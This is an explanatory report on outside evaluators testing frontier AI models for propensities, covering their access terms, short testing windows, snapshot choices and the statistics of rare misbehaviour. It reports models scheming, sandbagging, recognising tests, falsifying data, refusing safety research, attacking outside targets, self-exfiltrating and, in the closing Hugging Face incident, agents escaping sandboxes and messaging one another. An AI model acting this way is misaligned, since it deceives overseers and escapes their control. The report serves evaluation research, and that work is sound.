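# Outside Evaluators of AI Model Propensities and Their Dependence on Developers for Access

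## What propensity evaluators do and what they need from developers

A propensity evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to its user or sabotages a task it could have finished. A handful of organisations outside the AI companies run such tests on frontier models, the most capable of their day. They include Apollo Research and METR, which are private, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. Because the companies own the models, they decide how long an outside evaluator may work, which version of a model it may test and what information it receives. They also have a large say in what the evaluator may publish.

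Most testing of AI models has measured capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws an informal but useful distinction between capability and propensity, which is what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) expresses the difference mathematically. In the usual statistical model of ability, a test-taker's chance of success rises as ability exceeds the difficulty of the task. More of a propensity is not always better, so the paper's model gives each task a lower and an upper bound, and a system does best when its propensity falls between them. For example, an investment task might penalize both recklessness and timidity. The usual ability model is a special case of this one. In the paper's experiments, systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in performance.

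A developer cannot infer a model's honesty from its capability scores, either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

### How a test works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will hide its abilities. The evaluator sets the model up as an agent, a program that can open files and run commands, and gives it a goal, such as helping a charity plant as many trees as possible. The agent also has to take an arithmetic test. One of its files is a memo from the charity's staff saying they will withdraw any model that scores above 50 per cent. Nobody tells the agent to cheat, but it now has a reason to give wrong answers on purpose, because being withdrawn would stop it from pursuing its goal.

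A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the evaluator runs the scenario 200 times with the memo and 200 times without it. The runs without the memo measure how good the model is at arithmetic. If scores are lower with the memo, the model is probably choosing to fail. Graders, who may be people or another AI model, then read the transcripts and mark every run in which the agent hid what it was doing. If they mark 14 of the 200 runs with the memo, the evaluator reports a rate of 7 per cent.

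With 14 cases in 200, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent. Rarer behaviour may not appear at all. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs on average, a batch of 200 runs will contain no misbehaviour about four times in five.

The rate also depends on how strongly the instructions push the model towards a goal. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, planted opportunities for misconduct in coding tasks inside Google's research code. Google's Gemini models did not take them unprompted, but sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be more goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version misbehaved half as often without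 a goal or a nudge, but there was no significant difference when the models were strongly nudged towards a goal. Apollo concedes that its tests measure capability and propensity together and that the two are hard to separate. Misbehavior after a strong push mostly shows that a model is capable of it. To learn what the model would do in ordinary use, an evaluator has to push less, which lowers the rates and so requires more runs.

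These evaluators worry most about scheming, which Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming* defines as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals", meaning goals the developers did not intend the model to have. Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* lists what a model needs to scheme: a goal, some awareness of its own situation, and the ability to conclude that deception would serve the goal. Evaluators cannot observe a goal directly, so they count covert actions such as lying, sabotage or deliberate underperformance. In the experiments Meinke describes, OpenAI's o1 lied about its actions in more than 85 per cent of cases when the researchers questioned it afterwards.

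Much of the best evidence about a model's motives comes from its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes to itself before it answers. If the arithmetic agent writes there that it should fail in order to stay in service, that is strong evidence that its suspicious score was deliberate. Evaluators prefer the raw trace to an edited or summarised version. They may also want more than one checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at a particular point in its training.

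The trace matters even more because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how this recognition can lead a model to underperform on a capability test or to present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is. A low rate of covert action can therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that it recognized the test.

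### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and was called ARC Evals until December 2023. Foundations and individual donors fund most of its work. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It is growing fast, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR has measured capabilities for most of its history, and has only more recently studied whether agents take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would catch them.

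Apollo Research has focused on deception since it started in May 2023. After its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts, and its work included building deception tests for the UK institute. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and philanthropy still funds its governance work and some of its research. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders, and Daniel Kokotajlo is the first of these directors.

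Apollo also sells a tool called Watcher, which its product arm, kept separate from research, introduced in February 2026. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher checks what coding agents are about to do, blocks risky actions and keeps a record. It works with agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Apollo also evaluates both companies' models. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* puts Watcher's traffic at trillions of tokens (units of text) a month. METR refuses payment for its evaluations, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation.

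The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits their tests with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave.

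### Why evaluators need permission

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, and evaluators sometimes do. Three of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* involved no company. All three covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download and run.

This route has serious drawbacks for most frontier models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a public product has safety filters that can mask what the underlying model would do, and usage limits that may leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Testing after release also comes too late to affect the release decision.

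The rest of the evidence exists only inside the company. It includes unreleased models and the raw reasoning traces that many developers hide from ordinary users. Developers guard training records even more closely. In a post arguing for outside assessment of training runs, Apollo Research says assessors could examine intermediate snapshots of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the signals that rewarded it, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. This makes sense, since a model that learned during training to look good to graders will also look good in Apollo's tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes similar demands from METR, which wants outside investigators of AI misbehaviour to be able to rerun the models involved, read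 complete transcripts and interview staff.

Companies give outside evaluators little of the access they need. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only the access any user has, and that a few had early or privileged access. Companies participate voluntarily, and evaluators depend on their goodwill. Several of the paper's authors work at Apollo, METR or Transluce, so it is partly the evaluators' account of their own position. Apollo has since gained closer access than most, with six of its staff working inside OpenAI for four months under a pilot announced in 2026.

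### What the terms cover

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: time, access to the model, and information about the model. They wrote with dangerous capabilities in mind, but the division works well enough for propensity testing.

The time developers give evaluators before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. An evaluator with little time can run existing tests. Designing a new scenario or rerunning one that broke takes longer, and a propensity test may need both if the model has begun to recognise the old scenarios.

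For access to the model, Charnock and colleagues use three depths:

| Depth | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning traces, several snapshots or the safety filters switched off |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and train it further on chosen data |
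| White-box | See and alter the model's internal activity in full, and train it further by methods of the evaluator's own design |

The black-box row includes very different levels of access. An evaluator who sees only final answers and one who reads raw reasoning across five snapshots both have black-box access, but the second is much better able to tell a mistake from a lie. Grey-box access helps with the counting problem in the arithmetic example because word probabilities let an evaluator estimate how likely a response is without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

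Information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. A company might share full reports and transcripts of its tests, or only an assurance about the results. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal ones. Fuller records would help an evaluator judge whether a model that rarely deceives in tests is well behaved or has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo raised this doubt about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

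The scheme leaves out a fourth term, the right to publish. An evaluator's findings often reach the public through the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards sometimes omit the evaluators' methods and even their names. Testing contracts are usually confidential, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Apollo noted that it had Anthropic's permission to publish its comparison of the two versions of Claude Opus 4.

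Early outside evaluators had very little of this. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. It had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could take in longer texts and solve problems better, and it could not train the model further. A confidentiality agreement covered all the work. After some people mistook METR for an auditor, it set out these limits in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*. It explained that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. It described the exercises as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or as research collaborations.

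Even that limited access then seems to have stopped. In 2024 a commentator reviewed the companies' public statements and concluded that METR had apparently had no special access since those tests, although many people in AI safety assumed otherwise. The only recent example of early access the commentator found was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with the UK institute. METR's own list of evaluations is consistent with this account, with no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. Since then METR has listed 11 evaluations in partnership with developers, the latest on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. However, partnership does not always mean early access. METR's report on GPT-4o came out in August 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the model.

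## How long evaluators get before a release

When developers let outsiders test a model before its release, the testing usually lasts days rather than weeks. The record is incomplete because companies often publish no dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gathers the durations that companies and evaluators have stated in system cards and evaluation reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Most of the table below comes from the passages quoted there. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the row for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

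| Model and release date | Evaluator | Stated testing window | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Capability |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Capability |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Capability |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks | Capability |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Capability |
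| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Under a week | Propensity |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Capability |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Propensity |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Propensity |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Not stated; first snapshot 12 days before release | Propensity, no formal assessment |
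| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Capability (biology) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None before release | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Propensity |

Outside evaluators had eight days or less for every propensity test with a stated time window. METR had two to three weeks for its capability tests of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, still less than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It came closest with GPT-5, which it could access four weeks before release and tested for three, but it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals match its developers' intentions.

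The comparison is rough because most of the propensity rows concern one developer, Anthropic, and miclchen warns that models with published durations may not be typical.

The UK institute has also begun to lose access altogether. Anthropic let it test Claude Mythos 5, a model then restricted to selected US organisations, but withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

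### What fits into a window

Evaluators have less time to work than the full period between first access and launch. The system card comes out with the model, so evaluators must finish early enough for the developer to include their findings. METR got o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. It got its first snapshot of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Evaluators also don't spend every day of access on testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent "at least 2–3 days" of it red-teaming, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

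Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of short notice. The UK institute received an early snapshot on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. That left at most five working days for the institute to test the model and for Anthropic to read the findings and prepare them for publication. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo also had less than a week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" and the evaluators' work as a "very rapid turnaround".

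In that time, an evaluator first has to get the model running in its test software and check that the model can use the tools in each scenario, because a broken tool can look like deliberate failure. Then it adapts its scenarios. In the tree-planting example, a new model might recognize that the memo about withdrawing high scorers is fake, so someone has to rewrite the memo and the files around it. The runs may take only hours. Afterwards, people read transcripts, starting with those an automated grader flagged, and try to tell lies from mistakes. If the model did something suspicious, they design follow-up experiments that change one detail at a time. Finally, they write up the results and agree on the wording with the developer.

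When time is short, follow-up work is the step most likely to be lost, because it depends on all the earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues find that even three weeks is usually too short for new or adapted tests, and that existing tests mostly catch obvious problems.

Limited time can leave questions unanswered, as in the UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the institute found that the model sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside its assignment. Astra's reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated. The finding is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published its results.

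Full write-ups also tend to come late. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described how the UK institute tests whether models sabotage safety research, including its tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Their report appeared in April 2026, about five months after Anthropic released that model.

### Rare behaviour and the number of runs

A short window can cause evaluators to miss rare misbehaviour because it limits how many runs they can do. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after *n* clean runs. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could therefore still be as high as 1.5 per cent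 after 200 clean runs, or 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

The same equation gives the number of runs an evaluator needs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

An evaluator needs 22 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of misbehaviour that occurs in 13 per cent of runs, and about 750 if it occurs in 0.4 per cent.

In the UK institute's cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, about one in seven batches of 500 runs would contain no attacks, and the institute could then have reported that the clearer instructions solved the problem.

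Apollo found a rarer behaviour when it gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A batch of 100 runs was enough to detect this in Sol but would have missed it in Astra about 84 per cent of the time. Apollo also ran 20,000 controls in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra never falsified labels in them. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate in the controls was probably below 0.015 per cent, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

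Apollo tested Astra for three days in total, running one task 30,000 times and covering six environments. An evaluator with fast access can therefore collect many runs in a short time, but it cannot produce new scenarios as quickly.

### Why scenarios are the tighter limit

More runs of the same scenario reveal little about how a model behaves in other situations. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview many people in a few towns, and their formula works here too. With *m* scenarios and *k* runs of each, the number of independent runs that the results are really worth is

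*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. Take six scenarios with 1,000 runs each, and suppose that *ρ* is 0.1. The 6,000 runs are worth about 60 independent ones. With a million runs of each scenario the figure would still be about 60, because it can never exceed *m*/*ρ*.

In the extreme case, the scenario alone determines whether the model misbehaves, so repeating a scenario adds no information. An evaluator who sees no misbehaviour in six scenarios then has only six observations, and the model might still misbehave in as many as 39 per cent of situations. To lower that figure to 2 per cent, the evaluator would need about 150 scenarios with no misbehaviour.

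This calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of the situations that matter, but evaluators pick situations that should tempt a model. A clean result on six of them is therefore stronger evidence than the formula implies. However, evaluators can only include temptations they have thought of. In the UK institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never sabotaged safety research. Andon Labs, which was mainly measuring how well the same model could run a simulated vending-machine business, saw it fix prices with competitors and lie to customers about refunds. The simulation's instructions were to do what it takes to maximize profits, which may partly explain the difference.

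Building a good scenario takes staff and days of work. Someone has to invent the organisation, write its files and emails, make sure the forbidden action is possible, and remove details that reveal that it is a test. Developers have a large advantage in this work. Anthropic's in-house audit of Opus 4.6 used about 770 scenarios, each run three times, with an earlier Claude model conducting the investigations. Anthropic has released a smaller public version of its auditing tool, called Petri, and the UK institute used an internal version of it to simulate the tools in its Astra tests.

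Automation of this kind should let outside evaluators test more in a short time. People still need to check whether the scenarios are convincing, and Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the institute's simulation.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 non-assessment

In one case, Apollo decided that it could not say anything useful about Claude Opus 4.6 in the time available. Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the gap between getting access and the release.

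Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. However, the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected those to take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. According to a system card statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, the testing should not be taken as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

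The UK institute tested the same model, Opus 4.6, for three working days and did report results. The model refused to help with safety research in 26 per cent of interactions, compared with about 60 per cent for two earlier Claude models. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, but when the institute asked it which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, more often than either of the older models. The institute cautioned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident it would not be caught.

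A published non-result is useful mainly because it stops readers from counting the evaluation as a pass. If the card had stated only that Apollo tested the model and found no egregious misalignment, most readers would have been wrongly reassured. The statement also shows that Apollo's existing tests no longer worked well on this model, which matters to anyone relying on similar tests elsewhere. It omits how often the model recognised the tests and how much time the new experiments would have needed. It also doesn't state whether Apollo asked for more time, so it is not proof that Anthropic refused any.

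A LessWrong post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, says the episode was "buried as a procedural footnote when it should be a flashing alarm". "Footnote" is unfair, since Apollo's statement has its own subsection in the card, next to the UK institute's. The complaint is stronger with regard to consequences, because Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received the second snapshot, without a conclusion from one of the two outside groups it had asked to look for misalignment.

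Seven months later Apollo took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, publishing its numbers with a warning. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo said that this awareness and the limited testing time meant low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Limited time weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of misbehaviour. The falsified labels still show that Astra sometimes falsifies data in at least one setting.

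### Why windows are short, and what could change

Charnock and colleagues list several reasons why developers give evaluators so little time. Longer evaluations require more staff time for supervision and can delay a launch. Outside access creates a risk of leaks, and evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so an evaluator who starts a month early may describe a version that nobody uses.

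Developers' own testers are also short of time. Anthropic says its staff, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could exploit this, but does not think the risk was significant in this case.

The risk of leaks probably depends more on what evaluators can see than on how long they have access. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs learns few additional secrets in a third week. Developers choose launch dates for commercial reasons, and competition makes delays costly.

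Late changes to the model are a harder problem, and they also affect tests of safeguards. The UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration.

Starting earlier would solve much of this if evaluators build their tests before taking the final measurements. They could design and debug scenarios on early snapshots, when nobody is waiting for results, and then repeat the finished tests on the release version in a few days. The UK institute did something like this with Opus 4.6, testing mainly on an early snapshot and later confirming that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

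OpenAI has given outsiders access much earlier than it now usually does. It began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before release, and its red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o about ten weeks before release, though OpenAI did not say how long each person had access. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI was also meant to cover models throughout their training, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo says OpenAI then narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

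Another reason to start early is that, as METR points out, some of the main dangers can arise before a model's public release, while the company is using it internally. OpenAI required Astra to pass the company's own alignment tests before staff could use it. An outside evaluation in the last days before launch comes too late to inform the decision about internal use.

Evaluators can also continue their work after a release. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published its review in March, five weeks after the launch. METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and evidence rather than running new tests. Brundage and colleagues argue for continuing assessment because changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

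Evaluators who test a model after its release can still warn users, and they gain better scenarios for the next model. The developer can also add their findings to the system card. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on three dates in the month it came out.

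## Which version of the model evaluators are given

A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training, and an outside evaluator usually tests only one or two of them. The released version may behave differently, so someone who reads that a snapshot lied to its users has to work out whether the released model does too.

### How a model changes before release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A developer first trains the model to predict large amounts of text. It then trains the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, happens in this later stage. Any of these steps can create or remove unwanted behavior, and developers often add training data when they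 notice a problem.

Some of a finished product's behaviour comes from outside the weights. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation. The developer also builds a harness, the software through which the model uses tools, and adds filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Two evaluators can see different behaviour from the same snapshot if only one of them tests it with these additions.

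The developer chooses which version to share. By default, OpenAI shares models that it intends to make public or considers ready for production, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it, which can include "helpful-only" models trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early snapshots, and those working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model with and without its safety measures.

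A helpful-only model suits capability tests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. But it is a poor guide to propensities, because it lacks the training that shapes the released model's choices. For a propensity test, the best version is usually the one about to be released, in the set-up people will use, with earlier snapshots for comparison.

### From a snapshot to the released model

Suppose that, in the arithmetic test of the charity's agent, a snapshot failed on purpose and hid it in 14 of 200 runs, and the developer then did more safety training and announced that it had fixed the problem. Only a test of the new version can show whether this is true, and without one a developer can dismiss almost any bad finding as already fixed. The test needs more runs than one might expect. If the new version did the same in 7 of 200 runs, the improvement could easily be luck, because a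 gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the training had changed nothing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 7 to 3.5 per cent, the evaluator needs between 600 and 700 runs of each version.

Favourable findings about a snapshot can also fail to hold for the final model, because training continues after the evaluator has finished. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user or OpenAI's leadership asked for. A snapshot from early in such a run would look better than the final model. A model may also get better at recognising tests during training, so an apparent improvement between snapshots is not always real.

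### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Anthropic published Apollo's conclusions in the system card.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot was more proactive than earlier models when it schemed, and sometimes maintained its lies when questioned. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. Apollo still concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally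 or externally".

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt telling the model to pursue some goal at any cost, and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this omission was the only cause, and it made several kinds of changes to the model's training.

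Anthropic's own tests showed that the final model was much better than early snapshots in some areas. When a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products through a health advice app, early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Other problems remained in the final model, which would generally continue copying itself out of Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already started, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late.

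Apollo did not test the final model before its release. Anthropic acknowledged this in the card but said it believed the model's behaviour in such scenarios was now roughly in line with other deployed models, based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated auditing tool. In a later report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) noted that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic probably could not have rerun them exactly.

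Evaluators have good reason to keep their tests private, because published material can end up in a model's training data. Opus 4's training data included about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment on deceptive models. Early snapshots sometimes repeated fictional details from the transcripts, and Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment.

Anthropic's evidence of a fix also has a weakness. As an experiment, Anthropic had trained Opus 4 on a few dozen tasks created with the auditing tool, so a little of the model's training resembled the audit. This probably had little effect, since Anthropic saw no appreciable change in behaviour even in the areas the tasks targeted, and the tool generates new scenarios during the audit. In general, though, a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test learns less from that test each time. Apollo Research's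 *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) raises a similar concern about reasoning traces. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the traces may stop revealing what is wrong.

Apollo Research's June 2025 comparison, in which scheming halved only in the runs without a nudge, also gave results for each task. With a strong nudge, the released model schemed less on four of the seven tasks and more on three. Without a nudge, it schemed less on five and more on one, and on four it did not measurably scheme. However, the released model still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which does not fit well with Anthropic's belief that it was in line with other deployed models.

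These results only partly fit Anthropic's explanation. If excessive obedience to system prompts had caused most of the scheming, fixing it should have reduced scheming most when the prompt pushed hardest, but Apollo found the opposite. This may be because Anthropic trained the model to resist prompts that asked for harm, whereas a typical Apollo prompt asked it to promote renewable energy and care about nothing else. The LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* had already suggested that Anthropic might be blaming system prompts for behaviour with other causes. The post also argued that a second outside assessment would have been worthwhile, although its author agreed that the release was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk.

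Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious, because it had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or which safeguards it planned to use. Looking back, Apollo called its advice a "soft recommendation" and wrote that it should have urged Anthropic to investigate where the scheming came from and do more safety training before deploying the model. Anthropic did do more training, so it did not simply overrule Apollo, though readers of the card could easily conclude that it did. On release day, however, Apollo had not tested the version that Anthropic was releasing.

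### Other releases

Outside evaluators have rarely published a comparison as detailed as the one for Opus 4. METR, for example, tested an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 rounds of testing for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, but its short entries mention a snapshot for only seven.

| Release | Evaluator | Version tested | Result of comparing versions |
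|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier snapshot | No comparison |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo | Early snapshot, then the released model | Scheming halved without a nudge; no significant change with a strong one |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Mainly an early snapshot, then the final model | Conclusions seemed to hold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, February and March 2026 | Apollo | Near-final snapshots | No comparison of snapshots listed |
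| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo | Snapshot representative of the final model, plus earlier ones | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than baseline models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Apollo | The model, plus pre-release snapshots | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than baseline models |

OpenAI has let Apollo see several snapshots of at least two models in 2026. The listed conclusions are reassuring about catastrophic risk, but they do not show whether milder deception became more or less common between snapshots. Describing a snapshot as "near-final" or "representative" also requires some trust in the developer, because an evaluator who cannot see the training cannot independently check what changed after the snapshot.

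### The case against testing only the final version

Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them, because companies gain so much from using them to speed up their own research. But outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

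Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what external testing can miss. A misaligned model might start running without authorisation inside the company, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before any release. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs, and an evaluator cannot learn about these controls from the model alone.

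In its post on training-run assessments, Apollo Research also argues that testing intermediate snapshots could help detect scheming. It reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and people cannot understand its reasoning. Both could be true of the final model but not of the model halfway through training, when its reasoning traces might still show a goal plainly. Testing snapshots helps only if scheming is easier to spot at that stage. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain about it, and notes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments.

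### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence for Apollo's position is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI built for internal use and did not intend to release.

The trouble began while OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning in May and June. In many of the training tasks, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared software service, and by 26 May another had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the staff who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant it was.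 They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

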